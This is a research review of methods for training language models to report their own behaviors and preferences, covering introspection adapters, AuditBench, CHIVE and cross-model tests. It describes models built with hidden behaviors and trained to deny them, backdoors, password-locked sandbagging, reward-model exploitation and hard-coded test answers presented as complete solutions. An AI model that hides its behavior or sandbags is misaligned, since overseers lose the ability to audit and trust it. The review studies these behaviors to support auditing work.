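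Goel and colleagues blamed the lack of variety in their training data. They left open whether a better adapter could help the original model answer questions about itself, which is close to asking about native preferences.

### One adapter for many behaviors

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviors. Most of their experiments start from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished model that has already been through post-training. Let M stand for this starting model. The researchers fine-tune each copy of M to show a known behavior, which adds a set of weights Δᵢ to copy i. Then they train one adapter, A, across all the copies. If x is a question about the model's behavior and y is a correct description of what copy i learned, the training minimizes the average of

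−log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

over copies and questions. Here p is the probability that copy i, with the adapter attached, gives the description y. Only A changes during this training. Since copies often get the same question but need different answers, A can't just store one answer. It has to make use of something that differs between the copies, and the only thing that does is Δᵢ.

The researchers built 682 copies in eight categories:

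| Category | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Refers to tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors (behavior that appears only under a certain condition) | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who puts safety first |
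| Sandbaggers (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |

Their main adapter used six of these categories, leaving out the last two.

After supervised fine-tuning, the adapter still often led models to describe behaviors they didn't have, so the researchers added a round of DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They collected reports from model copies that the adapter had not seen and had a language model score from 1 to 10 how well each report matched the implanted behavior. The preferred report in a pair had to score at least 7, and the rejected one at least 2 points lower. Other pairs contrasted the correct description with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This stage improved reports in every category they tested.

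The judge compares each report only with the implanted behavior, so a true statement about a habit that Llama already had gets a low score. The scoring guide gives 3 or 4 out of 10 to statements that could be true of any AI. DPO can therefore discourage accurate reports of native behavior as well as invented reports.

### Models trained in other ways

Unlike Goel's adapters, this one worked to some extent on models that differed from those in its training. The main test used the 56 versions of Llama that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and was further trained not to admit it.

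In the standard test, an AI agent questions one of these models, with or without extra tools, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison and 44% for the best tool that inspects a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, about one percentage point below the adapter, for a tool that has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with no special tool.

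Allowing ten guesses also means that wrong ones are not penalized. The reporting rate, the share of a model's own answers that correctly describe its behavior, measures self-reports more directly. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description.

A harder case was a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It had 52 habits, all serving the hidden objective of scoring well. Over 100 questions, it reported 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that its original training had not directly instilled. But it never stated the objective behind them, which is the kind of information developers would probably most like to have. The adapter had only been trained to describe one behavior at a time.

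### Larger models and more varied training

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important reason for their improvement on Goel's results. They trained adapters for Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on new behaviors from the training categories. The reporting rate rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

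More varied training also helped, but less so on unfamiliar models. When the number of training categories for the 14-billion-parameter model increased from one to seven, its reporting rate on new behaviors from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. Including benign roleplay in Llama's training lowered the reporting rate on AuditBench from about 40% to 26%, perhaps because the adapter partly learns what kind of answer to expect and so became less inclined to report harmful behavior.

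An adapter can also memorize the copies it was trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter on 520 copies of Qwen3-14B. Within 300 training steps, its errors on those copies had almost vanished, while its results on AuditBench had stopped improving. To make memorizing harder, they averaged the weights of pairs of copies and trained the adapter to describe both behaviors of the merged model. This raised the reporting rate by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. They still expect difficulty when the tested model acquired its behavior in a very different way from the training copies, such as through reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. Many of a finished model's native preferences may come from reinforcement learning.

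### Invented behaviors

A high reporting rate doesn't show that a user can trust any single report, because the rate doesn't count false claims. Shenoy and colleagues call the false-positive rate high. The adapter often makes a model claim to have one of the behaviors from the training when it has none of them, especially when the model is the original Llama.

They tested the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, built for an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers included a claim of some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models trained to do other things. At these rates, about 68% of such claims would be true if half of all models underperformed deliberately, but only about 10% would be true if one in twenty did.

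Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the released adapter for Qwen3-14B on eight fine-tuned models. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer was correct. The success rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into English replies but 0% for one that switched to French entirely. Across all eight models, 59% of the answers described behaviors the models had not been trained to show. The adapter's two best results may partly reflect memorization, because both behaviors were probably in its training data, though Kutsyk and Zieliński could not confirm this.

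One of the eight models is particularly relevant to native preferences because its fine-tuning, on 3,300 ordinary instructions with responses written by people, only strengthened an existing tendency to give thorough answers. The model mentioned this tendency in response to 55 of the 100 questions without the adapter but only 36 with it, and most of its other answers with the adapter described invented quirks. The 55 correct answers may not show much self-knowledge, since any assistant might call itself thorough, but training meant to help models report native behavior should not replace true statements with false ones.

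Questioning a model without an adapter is hardly more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) finds that Llama 3.3 70B gives unreliable answers about itself, both as released and after being fine-tuned to pursue a hidden objective.

### Behaviors that came before the adapter

Attaching the adapter to the original Llama is the most natural way to ask about native behavior, but nobody has a complete list of Llama's native behaviors to check the answers against. Shenoy and colleagues got around this by using a starting model in which they knew about one behavior. The test had four steps:

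1. They took a model from AuditBench, which already had a hidden behavior, and used it as the starting model.
2. They fine-tuned copies of it, adding a backdoor or a harmful role to each.
3. They trained an adapter across the copies to report only the behavior added in step 2.
4. They attached the adapter to the starting model itself, with nothing added, and asked about its behavior.

They did this for two behaviors. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated other users normally. The other, when given an impossible programming problem, hard-coded the test answers and presented the code as a complete solution. For comparison, they also measured reporting rates when the same behaviors were added to Llama after its adapter had been trained.

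| When the model learned the behavior | Reporting rate for the two behaviors |
|---|---|
| After adapter training | 22% and 26% |
| Before adapter training | 8% and 10% |
| Either behavior, no adapter attached | 0% |

There was good reason to expect a rate near zero in the second row. Every copy used to train the adapter had the old behavior, but the correct answers never mentioned it. The adapter could have done equally well in training by learning either of two rules:

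- describe whatever is unusual about this model
- describe whatever fine-tuning has added to the starting model

In step 4, the model should report its old behavior about as often as a new one under the first rule, whereas under the second it has nothing to report. The average rate fell from 24% to 9%, so the adapter seems to have learned something between the two. Shenoy and colleagues find it surprising that the rate did not fall further, since an adapter might well treat a behavior shared by all the copies as normal.

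The rise from 0% to about 9% is harder to interpret. The models had been trained not to admit their behaviors, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that before this training, such models often confessed readily when asked. The models may therefore have had the information even when the rate was 0%, and the adapter may simply have weakened the effect of their training to conceal it. Weakening that effect would not help a model report a native preference that nobody trained it to hide.

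Some correct reports may also be lucky guesses. Under the grading instructions, a report counts as correct if it identifies the right type of behavior, even if the details differ, and the adapter is known to invent behaviors. The 0% comes from models with no adapter attached, so it doesn't show how often an adapter would produce a matching report by chance. To find out, researchers could attach the same adapter to a model without the behavior. A rate well below 8% would show that the reports depend on which model is answering.

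The tests covered only two behaviors, and these adapters did not go through the DPO stage. DPO might have raised the rates, as it did elsewhere, or lowered them by discouraging reports of anything except the added behaviors.

### Why the test is only indirect evidence

The behaviors in this test were in Llama before the adapter, but they were not native. AuditBench had added them by fine-tuning, in this case on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the terms used for Plunkett's experiments, they are instilled behaviors that the adapter was never trained to report.

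The test resembles the native case in one important way, because the adapter never encounters a version of the model without the behavior. But the adapter may rely on the trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's internal activity, and a native behavior may not leave that trace. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviors emerged more diffusely.

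In Plunkett's third experiment, the preferences were native, but the reports all took the same form. Shenoy's adapter handles a much wider range of behaviors, but every behavior with a known correct answer came from fine-tuning. Neither study shows transfer to a native behavior of a different kind.

Other methods may be even less suited to behaviors already present. *LoRAcles* trains language models to take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about them, but a preference from pretraining has no separate adapter to use as input. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench, although its method is prone to inventing behaviors.

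### What a test on pretraining would need

A direct test would begin with a behavior that researchers had discovered by observing the model, such as Qwen3-4B's strong preference for the number 17. They would have to show, using checkpoints from each stage of training, that the behavior appeared during pretraining and survived post-training. It would have to survive because a model that has only been pretrained is hard to question about itself. The behavior should also be hard to guess from common sense.

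The researchers could then train an adapter on implanted behaviors of other kinds, attach it to the unmodified model, and ask about the native one. They would need a comparison model that lacks the behavior, to measure how often the adapter leads to the same report by chance. A copy of the same model with the behavior trained away would be a poor choice, because the adapter has learned to report changes made by fine-tuning. A better one would be a model from another family that favors a different number. It would need its own adapter, since an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, but the researchers could use the same list of implanted behaviors for both. If b stands for the native behavior, the measure of success would be

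(rate of reporting b in the model that has it) − (rate of reporting b in the model that lacks it)

If both adapters invent reports of b equally often, the false reports cancel out.

Preventing the adapter from inventing behaviors would be harder. Researchers could include the unmodified model in the training and label it as having nothing unusual to report. But if the model had an unusual native preference, that label would be false, and the training would teach the model to deny that preference. To avoid this, researchers could ask only about added behaviors in those examples and use different questions to test native ones.

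### Whether the adapters produce introspection

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, attached to a single layer, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations more than doubled the reporting rate. Such a small change could not store descriptions of hundreds of behaviors, so the details must come from the fine-tuned models.

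One copy of the model had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. While it answered questions about itself, words related to this behavior were detectable in its middle layers. They faded before the final layers without an adapter, but with one they persisted and appeared in the answer.

This suggests that the model has the information, but it may only be retrieving a stored description of its behavior, as Plunkett's models may have done. In the abstract of the conference version, Shenoy and colleagues refer to "faithful introspection" in both the fine-tuned copies and the starting model. In the full paper, however, they say they do not claim that the adapters necessarily produce introspection in Binder's sense, which requires privileged access.

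## Training on measured causes of ordinary behavior

Researchers can measure the causes of what a model already does instead of implanting behaviors. They change one part of a prompt, rerun the model several times, and see whether its behavior changes. The result is a counterfactual label, a correct answer to the question of what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

These counterfactual labels describe native processes, but each label concerns the cause of one behavior, whereas an attribute weight in Plunkett's experiments summarizes many choices.

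### How CHIVE finds causes

In most studies of this kind, researchers plant the cause themselves. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, then remove it and see whether the model's answer changes. The hint's effect is easy to measure, but the researchers always know in advance which part of the prompt to ask about.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows program built an automated system, CHIVE, to find causes that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

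1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behavior.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses, and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

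In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction between 0 and 1 by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the error occurred only once in 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" rather than the arithmetic. Even with a comment explaining what the two numbers did, it was wrong about 73% of the time.

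Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and drop it otherwise. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each one plausible enough to test.

To save money, the researchers measured the rates for the training data with 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. If an edit had no effect on a behavior that occurs half the time, the number of responses showing the behavior would still differ by five or more between two sets of 10 about 4% of the time, so a few of the training labels are probably wrong. But every label comes from rerunning the model rather than from the investigator's opinion, so a cheaper investigator can produce equally valid labels.

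### Ordinary behaviors may lack the trace of fine-tuning

Before training any models, Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true, with or without help from one of the tools. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

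For claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped with implanted behaviors, including those in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behavior shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behavior is already in the prompt, and an observer needs to know how that cause is connected to the behavior. One tool's output described such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

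This strengthens the concern that methods developed on implanted behaviors rely on a trace that native behaviors lack. It doesn't establish whether the concern applies to Shenoy's adapters, which change how the model answers instead of reading its activity from outside.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The researchers trained each of two models on the results of an investigation into its behavior. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so any improvement in that model could not come from a more capable investigator's knowledge.

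They compared two training tasks, both of which continue a conversation in which the model has shown the behavior. In the prediction task, the user describes an edit and asks whether it would have changed the behavior, and the model learns to answer yes or no. In the explanation task, the user asks why the model behaved as it did, and the model learns to write a report listing the causes, the experiments that support them, and the ideas those experiments ruled out.

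The main test of transfer used planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one version, the user asked whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly and gave an opinion first. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue such as a check mark next to one option. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every test case, but in only half of them did it depend on the hint. The model therefore couldn't succeed by checking for agreement. The published rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers give these accuracies:

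| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Both models improved on both types of hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to nearly every question, and the larger model answered no to nearly every one. Answering yes more or less often could not by itself raise accuracy above 50%, so the models must have become better at distinguishing the cases. The larger model still answered yes too rarely after training, and its AUROC suggests that it can distinguish the cases better than these accuracies show.

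Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training on the causes of behavior that transferred to an entirely new setting. The result is also relevant to uses people care about, such as learning whether a patient's suggestion swayed a diagnosis. But the models always answered the same form of question, whether a given edit would change a given behavior, and removing a hint is a simple edit.

On new claims from CHIVE itself, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, both for ordinary conversations and for those from an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behavior. They did slightly better than Opus when the researchers also included claims with vaguer causes. A developer could get about equally good predictions of a small model's behavior by showing the conversation to a stronger model, but may have no stronger model to use for this when studying its most capable one.

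### Explaining without being given a cause

A yes-or-no prediction has little practical value, because anyone who can describe the edit and run the model can make the edit and see the result. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also asked the models trained on explanations why they had given their answers to the hint questions. They counted a response as correct if it attributed the answer to the hint when the hint had changed the answer, and did not otherwise.

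Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen3.5-397B, slightly above Opus's 0.64, but did not improve for Qwen3-8B. Before training, the smaller model almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, it cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where this was correct and 82% of those where it was not, so it had learned to mention hints but not to recognize when they had mattered.

The researchers also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the trained models helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did better with the conversation alone. The explanations misled the strong predictors because they were confident and specific but often wrong.

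This task might be harder for at least two reasons. The model has to find the cause among everything in the prompt, whereas a prediction question gives it a candidate. The training examples are also less reliable. An experiment shows whether an edit changed the behavior, but the investigator's full account of the cause may be incomplete or partly false, and the model learns to imitate it anyway. In a small subset of cases with one clear trigger, the trained models did name the trigger more often. Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test.

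### Telling users what an answer relied on

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual labels to answer a narrower question that many users would have: when a model agrees with an answer they suggested, would it have given that answer without the suggestion? If not, the model's agreement is not a useful second opinion.

To find out, the researchers asked each question once with the suggestion and four times without it. If c is the number of those four answers that match the suggestion, the rule is:

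- the suggestion was influential if the model's original answer matches it and c is 0 or 1
- the suggestion was not influential if the original answer differs from it or c is 3 or 4
- the researchers discard the case if the original answer matches and c is 2

The model ends each response with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers corrected only this line, using the label, and fine-tuned the model on its own responses with the corrected line in place. They measured the results by balanced accuracy:

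½ × (share of influential information the model credits + share of non-influential information it does not credit)

A model that always credits the suggestion scores 0.5, and so does a model that never credits it. Eleven untrained frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely credited the suggestion, but GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and 65% of the cases where it had not.

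On a smaller test set, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. With the labels shuffled between examples, the score stayed at 0.50, so learning the format of the final line was not enough to produce the gain.

These figures somewhat overstate what the models learned. Anyone could score between 0.76 and 0.89 just by saying the suggestion influenced the answer whenever the two match. On a fairer test, which includes only answers that match the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, which this rule can't explain.

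Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the skill transferred to other sources of information. The full training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of tools, and answers from another AI. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Source of the information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
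| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question (new) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| A claim of expertise (new) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| A note in the system prompt (new) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tools, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training on four sources helped with two of the three new ones, though the gains shrank when the researchers reworded the information. This broader training also helped with long passages arguing for a wrong answer, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the training run. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but the trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer only 8–9% of the time when it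 had influenced them.

Training can transfer little even within a single response. In another comparison, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in the reasoning it writes before answering. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50.

Goel's adapters also failed on new kinds of behavior when their training covered only one kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar result by Hase and Potts (2026), whose training method raised scores by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. Success on hints is therefore weak evidence about ordinary behavior. CHIVE avoids part of this problem by training on varied causes and using hints only as a test.

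### The cross-model test

A model trained on thousands of facts about itself may have learned only what any other model could learn from them. To check for privileged access, researchers train a second model on the same facts and compare the two, a method Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 30,000 questions about the models' own responses, such as what the second character would be, and then tested them on sets of prompts left out of training.

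| | Llama 70B predicts | GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's behavior | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's behavior | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Testing both directions matters because one model may be better at such questions in general. Suppose that b is the benefit of predicting oneself and s is Llama's advantage in general skill. Then, if these simply add up,

b + s = 48.5 − 31.8 = 16.7

b − s = 49.4 − 36.6 = 12.8

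so b is about 15 percentage points and s only about 2. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The models may have succeeded by silently working out their responses, since they failed when the response was long. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of their own film reviews or the names of the main characters in their own stories.

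The benefit also disappeared when models predicted whether outside pressure would change their answers. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a user replied "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. Models had no advantage in predicting whether a user's stated opinion would sway them, either.

### Conflicting results for the same two models

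Karvonen and colleagues applied the cross-model test to their prediction task with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. For both sets of claims, the other model predicted as well as the model the claims described. All four trained versions came close to Opus or matched it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found the opposite with the same pair. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained each model to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would then be. The scores below cover only whether the answer would change, and average the results for "changed" and "unchanged" cases on a scale from 0 to 100.

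| | Qwen3-8B predicts | Llama-3.1-8B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's behavior | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's behavior | 71.3 | 74.2 |

Each model predicts its own behavior better than the other model does, by 16.5 points for Qwen and 2.9 for Llama. By the same calculation as before, a model gains about 10 points from predicting itself, and Qwen is about 7 points better in general.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs and offer two possible explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, as Binder's mixed results suggest. Or a model may have to learn what the target generally does before it begins to use information about itself. The general pattern is quick to learn with one type of hint, but CHIVE covers so many behaviors that both models may still have been learning the general pattern when training ended. If so, an advantage should appear with more data.

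The design of the hint task suggests another explanation. Li and colleagues chose the hinted option at random from four, so it should differ from Qwen's own answer about 75% of the time. Qwen's answer changed in 67% of all cases, or roughly 90% of those where the hint differed from its own answer. Qwen could therefore predict its own behavior by answering the question without the hint, then saying "changed" if that answer differs from the hint. By these figures, this rule would score about 91, slightly more than the trained model did.

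To apply the rule, Qwen needs only its own answer, not any information about how the hint affects it. Llama's answer would often differ from Qwen's, so Llama would make mistakes when predicting Qwen. Llama received a weaker hint, presented as the answer to an earlier, unrelated question, and followed only about half of the hints that differed from its own answer. The rule would score only about 62 for Llama. Predicting Llama's behavior requires some information about when a hint works, and Llama has almost no advantage in predicting itself.

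In CHIVE, both models can read the target's response, so the target gains nothing from being able to work it out. The behavior is also usually part of a long response, which a model probably can't work out silently. On this reading, the two studies don't conflict, because a model can know which single-letter answer it would give without having special information about what causes its longer responses. Researchers could check this by repeating the hint experiment with the target's original answer in the prompt, although the target would still have an advantage in working out its answer without the hint.

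### Which outsider to compare with

The result of a cross-model test also depends on the second model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald point out that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. A model could predict itself better than the other model does because of those differences, and not because it introspects. Having each model predict the other doesn't remove this problem, since each may find its own habits easier to learn.

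Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the choice of outsider can matter. They trained several models to describe what particular patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent, and a language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. But Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model with the same architecture, scored 77.0. Models whose internal activity resembled Llama-3.1-8B's generally gave better descriptions. With only Llama-3-8B as the outsider, the researchers would have found no privileged access in this test.

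The newest positive result, from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, also depends on the comparison. The paper describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does in its normal role as an assistant. On five unfamiliar tests, such as detecting lies and flattery, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

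However, a more capable outside model that had no such training scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations. Outsiders can therefore do better than 0.68, so something must have gone wrong when the two larger models learned the task. The observer's lead over the best outsider was about 0.08, and it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering: the observer scored 0.823 and the outsider 0.822. The observer may have some information that others lack, but the difference between 0.907 and 0.684 greatly exaggerates its advantage.

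Most of the observer's success came from supervised fine-tuning on questions about what the assistant would do or why it had responded in a certain style. Data like CHIVE's was used only in a later reinforcement learning stage, which raised the observer's AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering.

Although the researchers trained only the observer to answer their questions, the training raised the AUROC from 0.776 to 0.892 when they put the questions directly to the assistant. They don't know whether the skill transferred from the observer to the assistant or whether the assistant's behavior became easier to recognize.

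### When an accurate report is enough

Song and colleagues argued in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model's report should count as introspection only if the model has better access to the fact it reports than an outsider does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this access to hunger, which people feel in themselves but can only infer in others.

If an outsider with the same evidence would give the same report, a developer can ask the outsider, which has no reason to protect the model. The report will also be wrong whenever the visible evidence is misleading. Singh and colleagues had models predict labels derived from the models' own internal activity. The task seemed to require internal information, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes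 that models can have privileged access on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

However, a user who wants to know whether a suggestion changed an answer needs only a correct reply. Zhou and colleagues present accurate reports as useful in themselves and do not claim that their models introspect. With their labeling method, checking ten pieces of information in a prompt would take 40 extra answers from the model. The trained model reports what it relied on in the same response as its answer, though it still errs in about one response in six.

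This defense works best when someone could run the experiment and the report only saves them the effort. Karvonen and colleagues give an example where no clean experiment exists, that of determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but never said so. A conversation with such a model may look exactly like one with a model that suspected nothing, so neither a person who sees only the conversation nor a model whose reports rely only on it can tell the two apart.

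## Whether a report depends on the preference it describes

A model can report a preference accurately even if the preference plays no part in producing the report. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model to choose condos with high ceilings for Macbeth, and the model later says that he likes high ceilings. Researchers hope for this chain of causes:

- training → preference → report

But training may instead have two separate effects:

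- training → preference
- training → report

In that case, the examples gave the model a preference to act on and a fact about Macbeth to repeat when asked. The report matches the preference only because the same training produced both. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, but earlier researchers had noticed it. Betley and colleagues, for example, wrote that they could not tell whether their models' reports depended directly on the preferences or merely came from the same training data.

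Comparing reports with choices can't settle the matter. Let p be the weight that affects the model's choices and k the weight in its stored description, and suppose that

report = a × p + (1 − a) × k

After training, the preference p and the stored description k are both about +80 for ceiling height, so the model reports about 80 for any value of a. If researchers then lower p to 20 without changing k, the model will report 20 when a is 1, 50 when a is 0.5, and 80 when a is 0. Changing the preference alone is hard, because another round of fine-tuning might also rewrite the stored description.

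### When stored descriptions go wrong

A stored description can be useful as long as it stays true. Morris and Plunkett worry about unfamiliar situations, because training can't give a model a correct fact about itself for every one of them. A model fine-tuned on lotteries may store the fact that it is risk-seeking, yet be cautious when choosing between medical treatments. If it repeats the stored fact, it will describe its medical choices wrongly. A report that depended on how the model was actually choosing would be more likely to be right.

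Further training can also make stored descriptions out of date, though it doesn't always. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in many other ways. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers to the same questions. At each stage they measured the models' behavior and asked them to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

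| Stage | Harmfulness of behavior | Harmfulness according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After training on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings moved in the right direction both times, without any training on self-reports. But the correct answers reversed about 83% of the rise in self-rated harmfulness and only about 44% of the rise in harmful behavior. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. The behavior score counts only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, which may exaggerate the harm that remained. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated the repair.

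The experiment can't rule out causal bypassing either. Each round of fine-tuning could have changed the behavior and the self-description separately, and to different degrees.

### Pretraining as the common cause

Experimenters do not instill native preferences through fine-tuning, so any common cause of such a preference and the model's report of it would have to be the model's original training. Pretraining text describes shoppers who pick the cereal with less sugar, and it includes articles that call sugar an important reason to reject a cereal. A model could learn its choices from the descriptions of shoppers and its reports from the articles. The reports would then match the choices because the text is consistent, even if nothing inside the model connected the two.

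The common-sense explanation is that a model's report of a preference is accurate because the preference caused the report. Post-training could also make a report accurate, since a developer's examples may teach a model both to be honest and to call itself honest.

The random labels in Plunkett's third experiment don't rule out this possibility, because the training may only have taught the models to express general knowledge more precisely.

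A stored description of an instilled preference is at least about that preference. Common sense is about people in general, so it can be wrong about a model even if neither the model nor the situation has changed.

### Changing an internal state directly

When Morris and Plunkett described the problem, they thought only one existing experiment avoided it, Lindsey's test of whether a model notices an injected concept, such as bread. The injected pattern might directly make a model say "bread", but it has no obvious connection with the claim that somebody has injected a thought. A model that makes this claim at the right times therefore seems to be responding to the change inside it.

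At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect a thought.

The model might still say yes without relying on the internal state, because the pattern could make it tend to mention bread, and saying yes gives it an opportunity to do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. This makes the alternative explanation less likely, but Morris and Plunkett later added a note that even this experiment might not avoid causal bypassing.

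A report may also depend on an internal state other than the one it describes. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injection in this condition too. They also failed to tell prompt manipulation from injection when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Their reports may have depended on a general sign that something was unusual.

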